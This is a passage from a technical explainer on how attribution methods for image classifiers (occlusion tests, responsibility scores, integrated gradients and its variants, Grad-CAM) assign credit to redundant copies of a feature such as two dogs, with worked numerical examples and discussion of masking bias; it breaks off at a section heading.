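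For S = {A, B}, the sum has the four terms of the four-way test, and the result depends on T. Suppose a picture contains three dogs, and the score is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. If the third dog stays visible, the interaction of A and B is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, the same as for two unrelated features. If the third dog is hidden, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The test can therefore miss redundancy completely if an overlooked copy stays visible.

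The test also requires knowing where the copies are. Searching every pair of regions in a 7-by-7 grid would take 1,226 pictures: the original, 49 with one region hidden and 1,176 with two hidden. *PredDiff* is a method that scores regions by how much the prediction changes when they are removed. According to *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), its version for pairs separates a pair's interaction from the individual effects. For the interchangeable copies, hiding both lowers the prediction by 0.90, while the drops from hiding each one separately add up to 0.04. The interaction is the second number minus the first, or −0.86.

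*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) instead measures how strongly the output depends on changing two patches together, which can reveal pairs that matter only when both change. In a photograph of a puma, the left and right whiskers scored 9.2 as a pair, compared with 8.2 for the eye and forehead. The examples were hand-picked, and the paper notes that not every picture has significant interactions. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the whiskers on one side would be enough or the network needs both.

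### Why confidence can make independent copies look redundant

Softmax can produce a negative interaction even when the copies add independently to the logit. This is easiest to see with the *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)) for a confidence p. The log-odds equal the class's logit minus a term for the competing classes. If the competing logits don't change, that term cancels, so the logit and log-odds give the same interaction.

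Suppose the log-odds are −3 without either copy and each copy adds 6:

| Visible copies | Log-odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 0.9999 |
| only A | 3 | 0.95 |
| only B | 3 | 0.95 |
| neither | −3 | 0.05 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **−0.86** |

The interaction in confidence is −0.86, the same as for the interchangeable copies above, although here each copy adds its full 6 regardless of the other. The interchangeable copies overlap in both confidence and log-odds. Their four confidences convert to log-odds of 2.94, 2.59, 2.59 and −2.94, which give an interaction of −5.17. If their contributions to the log-odds had been independent, the confidence with both visible would have been 0.9997 instead of 0.95.

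At low confidence, the distortion is reversed. The first two dogs in the copy-counting example have an interaction of about +0.46 in confidence, which makes them look dependent on each other, although each adds the same 3.1 to the logit.

PredDiff avoids this distortion because, as Covert and colleagues explain, it scores a removal by the change in log-odds. Confidence is still the right scale for checking whether the reported output would change noticeably, but the logit is better for finding out whether the network counts the copies separately. The logit should come directly from the network, since a confidence rounded to 1.00 could correspond to log-odds of 6 or 16.

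In a classifier that averages local logits, the interaction in the logit is zero if hiding one copy leaves the local logits everywhere else unchanged. A nonzero interaction therefore means that hiding A changed local logits outside A's region, either because the copies influence each other or because the hole disturbed its surroundings.

### Causes that appear only after another removal

The four-way test has a counterpart in the theory of causation. There, A counts as a cause if some set of other regions can be removed without changing the label, but then removing A changes it.

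Chockler and Halpern use a stricter definition, which treats the pair as the cause. It lets us hold these other regions fixed only at their actual values, so hiding B can't serve as a background condition. In the two-copy case, both definitions require the same two removals.

The *degree of responsibility* turns this into a number:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A region's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must be removed before removing it changes the label. If removing the region changes the label immediately, k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. A region whose removal never changes the label, whatever else is removed, has a responsibility of 0. If there are n copies of a feature and any one is enough to keep the label, each copy has a responsibility of 1/n, because the other n − 1 must be removed first.

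In the three-region example, suppose the label is "dog" whenever the score is at least 0.6. Hiding either a or b alone leaves the score at 1.0, but hiding both lowers it to 0.4 and changes the label. So k = 1 for both a and b, and each gets 1/2. Hiding c lowers the score only to 0.6, even if one copy is already hidden, so the label stays "dog". If both copies are hidden, the label has already changed. Hiding c therefore never changes the label, and c gets 0.

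These numbers depend heavily on the threshold:

| Lowest score for "dog" | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.3, any single region, including c, is enough for the label, so all three count as copies. With a threshold of 0.8, the label requires c and at least one dog. The scores are the same in all three rows. Responsibilities need not add up to 1 or to the score, so unlike the Shapley value, they don't divide a fixed amount of credit.

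The same caution applies to the confidences in the four-way test. When A drives the prediction, a threshold of 0.5 gives A a responsibility of 1 and B a responsibility of 0. If the threshold is 0.3, the confidence of 0.40 with B alone is high enough, so each copy gets 1/2. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, 0.40 may well be the highest confidence, so the label could stay the same with B alone even though A contributes far more.

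### When the hole changes the prediction

All these tests assume that the output changes because evidence has gone, but a blank patch may itself change the output, because photographs with blank patches are unlike anything in most training sets. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect *missingness bias*. For ResNet-50, they blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. When half of each picture was black, the model's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the picture black, most of the new labels had little to do with the old ones.

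Such a bias could make one of two interchangeable copies appear to drive the prediction. Suppose the confidence is 0.95 with both copies visible, 0.93 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither, and that a hole over A looks like part of a crossword and lowers the log-odds by 3. The confidence with only B visible then falls from 0.93 to 0.40, and the confidence with neither falls from 0.05 to 0.003. These results look almost exactly like the case in which A drives the prediction. A useful control is to cover an equally large piece of plain background while both copies are visible. If that hole also lowers the log-odds by 3, the confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.49 even though no evidence was removed.

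Jain and colleagues avoided leaving a hole in the picture by using a small vision transformer. This kind of network receives a picture as a list of patches with their positions, so they could leave the hidden patches off the list. Most of the transformer's predictions stayed the same even when large parts of the picture were missing, and those that changed usually moved to a related class. This advantage depends on leaving the patches out instead of covering them. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches for a transformer trained on brain scans. In one scan, covering irrelevant patches changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour remained visible.

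To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and complete pictures. If p is a class's share of predictions on complete pictures and q is its share on masked ones, the bias is the sum of q × log(q / p) over all classes. A shift from an even split between "tumor" and "healthy" to 20% and 80% gives a bias of 0.19, and no shift gives 0.

Retraining can reduce the problem. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out, which made its predictions change much less when patches were removed. But the retrained network may divide its reliance between copies differently from the original, so testing it may not show which copy drives the original's prediction. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and adjust its logits with a linear formula, fitted so that the prediction for a masked picture matches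 the prediction for the complete one. This correction reduced the measured bias on medical pictures, text and tables. However, the formula is fitted to the same target even when the mask covers the object, so it might also remove part of the genuine change in the prediction when both copies are hidden.

The shape of the masked area probably matters too, because many scattered black squares look more like a crossword than one solid mask does. When *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* blacked out everything outside the labelled objects, the share of object cells with the right class changed by less than two percentage points in all five networks. For ResNet-50, it fell from 33.7% to 33.5%. A four-way test that hides one or two compact regions may therefore be distorted less than Jain and colleagues' results suggest.

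Correcting for unusual inputs can also change how many copies a map shows. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compared ordinary occlusion, which slides a patch across the picture and records the change in output, with a version that corrects for how unusual the masked pictures are. In a unicycle photograph with several targets, ordinary occlusion marked one target, while the corrected version marked all of them. Since both versions hide one place at a time, the output must still have responded to each target. One photograph is weak evidence, but it suggests that the masking itself can cause a map to show only one copy.

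### What to put in the hole

The traditional replacement for removed pixels is one plain colour. Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion by sliding a grey patch across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A plain colour removes texture and detail, but the shape of the patch may preserve the object's outline.

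Small differences in fill colour can change the result of a removal test. *AttributionLab* (2023) used synthetic pictures whose true background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour channel). Occlusion passed a test against the known correct answer when the fill was exactly that grey, but failed when the fill was black. Photographs usually have no such true background colour.

Filling a region with its own average colour hides less than filling it with a fixed colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) covered growing numbers of segments with eight kinds of fill. Filling each segment with its average colour changed the prediction less than using any single colour throughout, and the gap widened when the image was divided into more, smaller segments. A small segment has fairly uniform colour, so its average almost reproduces it. If an image contains two copies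 of a feature, this fill would make both seem less important than they are.

LIME hides random selections of image segments and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight plain colours as the fill for hidden segments. In a photograph labelled "band-aid", LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. The fill colour can also change the whole map. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight colours and found that the top segments for different colours agreed only slightly better than random selections would.

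Blurring a copy avoids a conspicuous patch but leaves some evidence behind. *Hide and Seek* (2026) notes that even a strong blur, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, largely preserves a region's average colour. Blur can also carry colour across the edge of the mask, so blurring one of two adjacent copies may spread colour from the other into the masked area. A copy that the classifier recognises mainly by colour, such as a strawberry, might survive blurring well enough to look redundant.

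Random noise removes the original content but adds a fine grain that photographs rarely have. *Hide and Seek* also describes filling the region with noise and then blurring the noise, so that neither the grain nor the original colours remain. *IBO* (2024) discusses drawing replacement values from the picture's own range of pixel intensities, in the context of microscope images of tissue. This keeps the overall statistics more realistic but can still leave visible artefacts.

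*Inpainting* uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. Lindl and colleagues scored each fill by the distance between the features of real and altered photographs, so lower scores mean greater similarity. The average-colour fill scored 30.5, an older inpainter called DeepFill 56.5 and a newer one called LaMa 6.7. Inpainting is therefore not always more realistic than an average-colour fill.

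A realistic fill can also fail to remove the feature. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, the mask left traces of the fruit at its edge, and LaMa used them to redraw the rose hips. A wider mask removed them. This failure is serious in a test of copies because a redrawn copy makes the original look redundant when it was never really removed. A second copy nearby might also prompt an inpainter to draw another one in the gap, though the rose-hip example doesn't test that.

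Realistic content can also add new evidence. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) inpaints regions towards the classifier's second-choice class and stops at half the picture, because beyond that the inpainter often just adds another object. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) replaced the background behind objects from nine broad classes. ResNet-50 classified 95.9% of the original pictures correctly, 88.1% with a black background and 83.8% with a background from a random class. A background from another picture of the right class gave 89.6%, only slightly better than black.

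*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* found that removal results on medical images changed with the replacement value, and there was no clear criterion for choosing one. It is therefore sensible to repeat the four-way test with fills that fail in different ways, such as a plain colour and inpainting with a widened mask, and to check by eye that the copy has gone. If A seems to drive the prediction when a plain colour is used, but the copies seem interchangeable when inpainting is used, the test is inconclusive.

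### The garden spider

A photograph of a garden spider in its web, from *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, shows how a removal test can overturn an explanation. ResNet-50's local predictions were "garden spider" on the animal and "spider web" on the web. When a solid mask covered the spider, several nearby web cells switched to "garden spider". This could mean the web serves as substitute evidence when the spider is missing.

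To test this, the paper removed the spider with a generative model instead. The web cells were still correctly classified as "spider web". Adding the original mask to this spider-free picture made some of them switch to "garden spider" again, whatever the mask's colour. The masked versions of the original and spider-free pictures should be nearly identical, since the mask covers the place where the spider was, so comparing them reveals little. The spider-free pictures with and without the mask differ only in the mask, which points to the mask as the cause of the switch.

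It is unclear why cells next to the mask switch to the spider class that it has just hidden. They also pick up the mask's unnatural edge, but that doesn't explain why they switch to that particular class. The label for the whole picture was "garden spider" both before and after masking, so a test that recorded only that label would have missed the change.

The effect seen with the spider may occur in other photographs. For ResNet-50, hiding the object raised the share of garden-spider photographs with at least one "garden spider" cell in the background from 33.3% to 66.7%. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, the share rose from 33.3% to 71.8%. The paper suggests that foliage or other surroundings may act as substitute evidence that the visible object partly suppresses. Given the spider test, the mask seems at least as likely a cause. These increases are among the largest in 1,000 classes, and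 each class has few photographs, so chance has probably enlarged some of them.

### Evidence beyond the object's outline

Across all classes, hiding the object usually made its class less common in the background. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* counted the photographs in which the right class came first in at least one background cell:

| Network | Object visible | Object hidden | Relative fall |
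|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% | 17% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% | 37% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% | 60% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% | 58% |

The paper concludes that transformers spread an object's evidence beyond its outline, which fits the way their patches exchange information. The high starting values for Swin and MaxViT support this better than the falls do. EfficientNet, a convolutional network, lost almost as large a share as Swin, perhaps because its cells also use pixels outside their own patch. The mask may also have caused some of the fall, so the paper advises caution.

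Because of this spread, hiding A's pixels is different from leaving A's cells out of the final average. Leaving out the cells keeps any evidence from A that has already reached the background or B. Hiding the pixels removes that evidence too, so B's own local logits may change. In a transformer, measuring with only B visible therefore gives B's contribution without evidence from A, which may be less than B's cells contribute in the original picture.

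## How do gradients and integrated gradients divide credit between copies?

A gradient-based method measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. One backward pass gives this rate for every pixel, so gradients take much less computation than removal tests, which hide a region and measure the drop in score. If each of two copies is sufficient on its own, neither gets any credit from the plain gradient or from leave-one-out. Integrated gradients can split the credit equally, but under some scoring rules a copy that is only slightly weaker than the other gets nothing.

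### Why the plain gradient misses both copies

Gradients need regions that can be partly visible. In the three-region example, let a, b and c now stand for each region's visibility, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). This smooth score matches all eight scores in the original table:

F(a, b, c) = 0.6 × (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) + 0.4c

The product (1 − a)(1 − b) is 1 when both copies are hidden and 0 when either is fully visible. The score rises at a rate of 0.6(1 − b) as a increases, 0.6(1 − a) as b increases, and 0.4 as c increases. In the full picture, at (1, 1, 1), these rates are 0, 0 and 0.4.

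These equal the leave-one-out credits because this score changes linearly with each region's visibility when the others stay fixed. In a real network, the two methods can differ.

A gradient of zero doesn't always mean that a feature is redundant. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The feature is necessary and has no second copy, but its effect has saturated. The plain gradient is zero both here and in the case of two redundant dogs, so it can't be used to distinguish saturation from redundancy.

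The softmax adds further saturation. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the gradient of a confidence p is the gradient of the class's logit multiplied by p(1 − p), plus terms for the other logits, which are zero if those logits don't change. In the copy-counting example, p(1 − p) is 0.24 with two dogs and 0.0015 with four. The gradients of the confidence are therefore about 160 times smaller with four dogs, although each dog still raises the logit by 3.1.

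### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the full picture alone. It starts at the baseline, fades the whole picture in and adds up the gradients along the way. *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an early paper on the method (2016), did this by scaling the brightness of an image from black to its normal level. For an input x and a baseline x′, the credit of feature i is

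IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

The factor in front is the total change in the feature, and the integral is its average gradient on the straight line from baseline to input. In the three-region example, the line runs from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so all three regions have the same visibility t at every point:

| Visibility t | Gradient for each copy | Gradient for c | Score |
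|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The gradient for each copy falls steadily from 0.6 to 0, averaging 0.3, while the gradient for c stays at 0.4. The credits are therefore (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the same as the Shapley values. Both copies get credit because, early on, neither is visible enough to substitute for the other, so both still affect the output.

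The credits add up to 1.0, the full rise in the score. This is the *completeness* property:

sum of IGᵢ over all features = F(x) − F(x′)

It holds because the rise at each small step equals the sum of the features' contributions to that step. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it especially desirable when a model's numerical output matters and not just its top label, as in estimating insurance premiums.

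A computer replaces the integral with a finite sum, which introduces a small error. With 200 steps and the gradient taken at the end of each step, as Miglani and colleagues do, each copy would get 0.2985 instead of 0.3.

### When integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree

Multiplying out the smooth score gives 0.6a + 0.6b − 0.6ab + 0.4c. The term −0.6ab corrects for counting the same evidence twice, and the equal split depends on how a method divides this term. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), integrated gradients divides such a product in proportion to the exponents. Both exponents in ab are 1, so each copy gets half of the correction and receives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in total.

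Suppose the score depends on the square of a's visibility, so that the copies' part is 0.6(a² + b − a²b). Squaring changes nothing when every region is either hidden or fully visible, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The Shapley value uses only these on-off scores, so it still gives each copy 0.3. Integrated gradients assigns two thirds of the subtracted a²b term to a and one third to b, which leaves a with 0.6(1 − 2/3) = 0.2 and b with 0.6(1 − 1/3) = 0.4. Copy b gets more credit because a has only a quarter of its full effect at half visibility, so the score responds to b earlier in the fade.

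How integrated gradients splits credit between copies depends partly on how the network responds to half-faded pictures, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Two classifiers could score identically on every removal test and still get different integrated gradients.

### The redundancy lemma and its ties

Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) state a general result about copies in *Greedy PIG*. Each feature has a mask value between 0 (baseline) and 1 (fully present). Suppose features 1 to t affect the output only through the largest of their mask values:

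g(w₁, …, wₙ) = h(max(w₁, …, wₜ), wₜ₊₁, …, wₙ)

The lemma says that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all t features the same score.

On the straight path, the copies' mask values are equal at every point, so they are always tied for the maximum. Raising one of the tied values raises the maximum, but lowering it changes nothing, so the maximum has no ordinary gradient there. The lemma doesn't specify how to handle ties and needs a rule that treats tied features alike.

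For the score 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4c, splitting the gradient equally between a and b when they tie gives credits of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Giving each copy the full 0.6 also treats them alike, but the credits (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) add up to 1.6, which violates completeness. A program that assigns the whole gradient to the first tied feature would produce (0.6, 0, 0.4).

Axiotis and colleagues see the equal scores as a weakness because someone could duplicate the strongest feature until its copies displaced all other evidence from the top ranks. Suppose a score is 0.9 if any of three copies is visible, plus 0.1 if a different cue is visible. Each copy gets 0.3 credit and the cue gets 0.1. Keeping only the three top-ranked regions preserves a score of 0.9, while keeping one copy and the cue would preserve the full 1.0.

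But completeness limits this effect, because the copies share a fixed total. With ten copies, each gets 0.09 and the cue moves into first place. In the three-region example, this happens with only two copies. The cue c ranks first with 0.4 and the copies get 0.3 each, although c alone gives a score of 0.4 and either copy alone gives 0.6. Integrated gradients can therefore rank copies too high for someone who wants varied evidence, or too low for someone who wants the best single region.

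A second lemma in *Greedy PIG* bounds the gap between a feature's integrated gradient and its *marginal gain*, the rise in score when that feature alone is uncovered. The gap is at most half the largest total interaction between one feature and all the others. For copy a, the marginal gain is 0.6 and the integrated gradient is 0.3, so the gap is 0.3. The interaction between the copies is −0.6, so the bound is also 0.3.

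Axiotis and colleagues note that an attribution meant to cover all features should give redundant ones equal scores. They want to attribute a prediction to a small number of features, so their method selects a top feature, makes it part of the baseline and repeats the calculation. The remaining copies of that feature then score zero.

### When one copy is slightly weaker

Two dogs in a photograph never provide exactly equal evidence. Suppose b is slightly darker or less typical than a, so its evidence has a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. For the score 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4c, integrated gradients follows the straight path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0.9, 1). At every point after the start, a is larger than b, so the maximum equals a and the gradient for b is zero. Integrated gradients therefore gives (0.6, 0, 0.4).

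The difference barely changes the Shapley values. If a comes first, it gets 0.6 and b gets nothing. If b comes first, it gets 0.54 and a gets the remaining 0.06. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.33 for a and 0.27 for b, and c still gets 0.4.

The table varies the strength of b and splits an exact tie equally:

| Strength of b | Integrated gradients, a | Integrated gradients, b | Shapley, a | Shapley, b |
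|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.330 | 0.270 |
| 0.99 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.303 | 0.297 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0.606 | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.660 | 0.300 | 0.360 |

Changing b by 2% moves all of the copies' credit from one dog to the other. The redundancy lemma does not rule this out, because it covers only features that enter the maximum with equal strength.

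The sharp maximum causes this. With the smooth score, integrated gradients at (1, 0.9, 1) gives 0.33, 0.27 and 0.4, the same as the Shapley value. The smooth score and the maximum agree whenever each region is hidden or at full strength, so no removal test that only hides or shows whole regions could reveal which rule the classifier follows.

Real networks probably lie in between. Replacing the maximum with LogAvgExp, the softened maximum discussed earlier as a pooling rule, makes the transition gradual. At a temperature of 0.1, a gets 0.37 of the credit and b gets 0.21. At 0.01, which is closer to a true maximum, a gets 0.56 and b gets 0.04. An integrated-gradients map that marks only one of two similar dogs may therefore reflect a very small difference between them.

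Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, give a similar example, the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the point (3, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight path, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so x₁ gets all 3 units of credit and x₂ gets none. But x₂ alone would produce an output of 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

| Order | Gain from x₁ | Gain from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 3 | 0 |
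| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2** | **1** |

Zhuo and Ge call the zero for x₂ inconsistent with intuition, though it matches leave-one-out, since removing x₂ alone leaves the output at 3.

### Noise from saturated stretches

The score can also stay nearly constant along much of the straight path. Miglani and colleagues plotted the logit for "harvester" as a photograph faded in from grey. Nearly all of the rise came in the first third of the path, and the logit then stayed almost flat.

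They split the path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total rise. By completeness, the credits from the flat second part add up to only 10% of the rise. One might expect that part to matter little, but across 2,500 ImageNet photographs its attribution map was larger than the map from the first part:

| Network | Share of the path before the split | Size of the second map relative to the first |
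|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 |

A map's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel credits, so a large map can still have a small sum if positive and negative credits cancel. The gradients in the flat part were smaller, but they were added up over more of the path. For Inception-v3, the complete map was more similar to the flat part's map (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the map from the part where the logit rose (0.63).

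Noise in an integrated-gradients map can make one of two equal copies of a dog look more important than the other. Completeness fixes the total attribution over the whole picture, but the errors within each dog may not cancel. A modest difference between the two dogs' attributions is therefore weak evidence that the network treats them differently.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, 2026) model the problem by adding random noise of constant strength to the gradient at every point. Each stretch of path then contributes to the variance in proportion to its length. For Inception-v3, the flat 72% of an average path would account for 72% of the variance but only 10% of the change in the logit. This estimate is rough, since Miglani and colleagues found that gradient size varies along the path.

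### Repairs that keep the straight path

Miglani and colleagues' remedy, *Left IG*, discards everything after the 90% point. In the smooth example, the score reaches 0.9 at a visibility of about 0.81. Stopping there gives each copy 0.29 and the cue c 0.32. The cue loses more credit than the copies because its gradient is still 0.4 near the end, when theirs are close to zero.

Walker and colleagues weight each gradient by how fast the score is rising at that point, so most of the credit comes from the stretch where the score rises fastest. In the smooth example, the rise slows from 1.6 at the start to 0.4 at the end, so the early part of the path gets more weight. This raises each copy's credit to 0.36, while c's stays at 0.4. Walker and colleagues say their method keeps completeness under certain conditions, including a score that never falls. The example meets these conditions, but the credits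 from their formula add up to 1.12.

Path-weighted integrated gradients, which Kamalov and co-workers introduced in 2025, allows any weight g(t) along the path. The 2026 paper gives the amount by which the credits miss the full rise:

F(x) − F(x′) − sum of credits = ∫₀¹ (1 − g(t)) F′(t) dt

Here F′(t) is the rate at which the score rises along the path. Completeness generally fails unless the weight is 1 wherever the score changes.

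The new method in that paper averages integrated gradients over many baselines on the path from the original baseline to the picture. With evenly spread baselines, this is the same as weighting the gradients by g(t) = t, which favours the end of the path. Each copy's credit falls to 0.1 and c's falls to 0.2. By the time a copy's gradients get much weight, the other copy is almost fully visible and has already made the first redundant.

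Kamalov and colleagues prove that this weighting cuts the variance of the noise to one third, and they confirm it in simulations with three simple functions. The typical size of the noise falls to 58% of its original value, but c's credit falls to 50% and each copy's to 33%, so each copy's credit is noisier relative to its size than before.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe a different kind of weighting. At each step, the method takes the rise in the score and divides it among the features with weights that add up to 1. Standard integrated gradients roughly corresponds to weights proportional to the gradients. An earlier method called IDGI uses the squared gradients, and the new one, ERIG, applies a softmax to them:

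weight of feature i = e^(gᵢ²/τ) / (sum of e^(gⱼ²/τ) over all features j)

Here gᵢ is the gradient and τ is a temperature. Where gradients are small, as they are on many saturated stretches of the path, the weights are almost equal, so no single noisy pixel gets much credit. Myana and colleagues find that τ = 3 works well for several networks.

The next table compares the results for exact copies under the smooth score and for the slightly weaker copy under the maximum:

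| Method | Exact copies: a, b, c | Weaker b: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.60, 0, 0.40 |
| Left IG | 0.29, 0.29, 0.32 | 0.54, 0, 0.36 |
| Weighted by the rise in score | 0.36, 0.36, 0.40 | 0.60, 0, 0.40 |
| Path-sampled, evenly spread baselines | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0, 0.20 |
| IDGI | 0.28, 0.28, 0.44 | 0.69, 0, 0.31 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.31, 0.33 |

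Exact copies receive equal credit in every row. The first five methods give the weaker copy no credit because its gradient is zero along the whole straight path, and reweighting zeros still gives zero.

ERIG appears to restore b's credit, but only because a softmax gives every feature a positive weight, including features with a gradient of zero. If the picture had a fourth region of blank wall with no effect on the score, ERIG would give the wall exactly as much credit as b. The exact ERIG figures in this small example mean little because its gradients are on a different scale from those of real networks, but b and the wall would tie at any temperature.

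### Choosing a different path

Completeness fixes the two copies' total credit, and the path determines each copy's share. With the smooth score, copy a's credit is 0.6 times the integral of (1 − b) as a goes from 0 to 1. A path that uncovers one copy fully before the other gives the first copy the whole 0.6. The Shapley value averages each copy's credit over the two orders.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) attributes to Sundararajan and colleagues a theorem that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always preserves symmetry. The paper adds that averages over several paths can preserve it too. An adaptive method, which chooses its path based on the model, might still give two particular copies equal credit.

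*Guided IG* is one such method. *FRInGe* (2026) explains in a short review of the field that Guided IG advances first along features with small gradients to avoid noisy or saturated stretches. This can give the weaker copy more credit. Whenever a is ahead under the maximum rule, b has a gradient of zero, so b advances until it catches up. With very small steps and an equal split at ties, the copies rise together to 0.9 and share 0.54 equally. Then a rises alone to 1 and gets another 0.06. The final credits are 0.33 for a and 0.27 for b, the same as their Shapley values. A program that takes larger steps and computes only one gradient per step may give different credits.

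Zhuo and Ge's method starts from the picture and works backwards, repeatedly changing the features that most quickly bring the network's internal representation closer to that of a reference picture from another class. In their example it ends at a new baseline, (0, 1), and gives x₂ some credit. The new baseline alone wouldn't have given x₂ credit, because x₁ also stays ahead on the straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 3). An idealised version of their path first lowers x₁ from 3 to 2, which gives x₁ 1 unit, and then lowers both features together, which splits the remaining 2 units equally. The resulting credits of 2 and 1 again match the Shapley value.

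Other methods use paths that are not designed to reveal copies at the same rate. *Blur IG* starts from a heavily blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to split the picture into components, and adds the dominant ones first. On such paths, a large or high-contrast dog would probably become recognisable earlier than a small or faint one. Suppose a's visibility rises as t and b's as t². With the smooth score, a then gets 0.4 and b gets 0.2, although each is sufficient and they are equally strong in the finished picture.

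*Manifold IG* uses a generative model to keep the intermediate pictures close to realistic data. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) also uses a generative model, and chooses the path by optimal transport, which looks for the way to turn one distribution of data into another with the least total movement. Realistic intermediate pictures avoid half-faded dogs. But if the generative model produced one complete dog before the other, the first dog would get most of the credit for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

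An attribution computed along a single path can also depend on how the model behaves far from the input. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a small bump in a two-dimensional function while measuring the attribution at a fixed, distant point. Integrated gradients changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and that point. In a photograph of two dogs, an odd response to a half-faded version could therefore shift credit between the dogs even if the classifier treats both alike in the finished photograph.

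*Reveal-IG* averages the network's output over many noisy versions of the picture at each step and gradually makes them more like the original. The averaging softens a sharp maximum because the noise sometimes makes the weaker copy the stronger one. In a simplified version with a constant noise level of 0.25, the copies with strengths of 1 and 0.9 get 0.33 and 0.24. These add up to slightly less than 0.6 because completeness now applies to the average output under noise. Because of the extra evaluations, one attribution for ResNet-50 took about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for standard integrated gradients.

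## Do class activation maps show every copy?

A *class activation map* marks which cells in the coarse grid near the end of the network support a class, whereas integrated gradients traces the score back to the pixels. In networks that average this grid, such as ResNet-50, two dogs with the same features are equally bright on the map, even if either one would be enough to support the class. In networks that process the grid further, the map can leave both dogs dark or mark a dog that had no effect on the score.

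### How Grad-CAM builds a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. It works with *feature maps*. A feature map holds one number of the feature vector for every cell of the grid, so a network with 2,048 numbers per cell has 2,048 feature maps. Each tends to respond to a particular visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every value in every feature map.
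2. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average is the weight of that map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results, cell by cell.
4. Set negative values to zero, because they count against the class.

In symbols, with y for the logit, Aₖᵢ for the value of feature map k in cell i and N for the number of cells:

weight of map k = (1/N) × sum over all cells i of ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ

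brightness of cell i = max(0, sum over all maps k of (weight of map k) × Aₖᵢ)

Programs usually scale the result so that the brightest cell is 1, then enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

### Why average pooling treats equal copies equally

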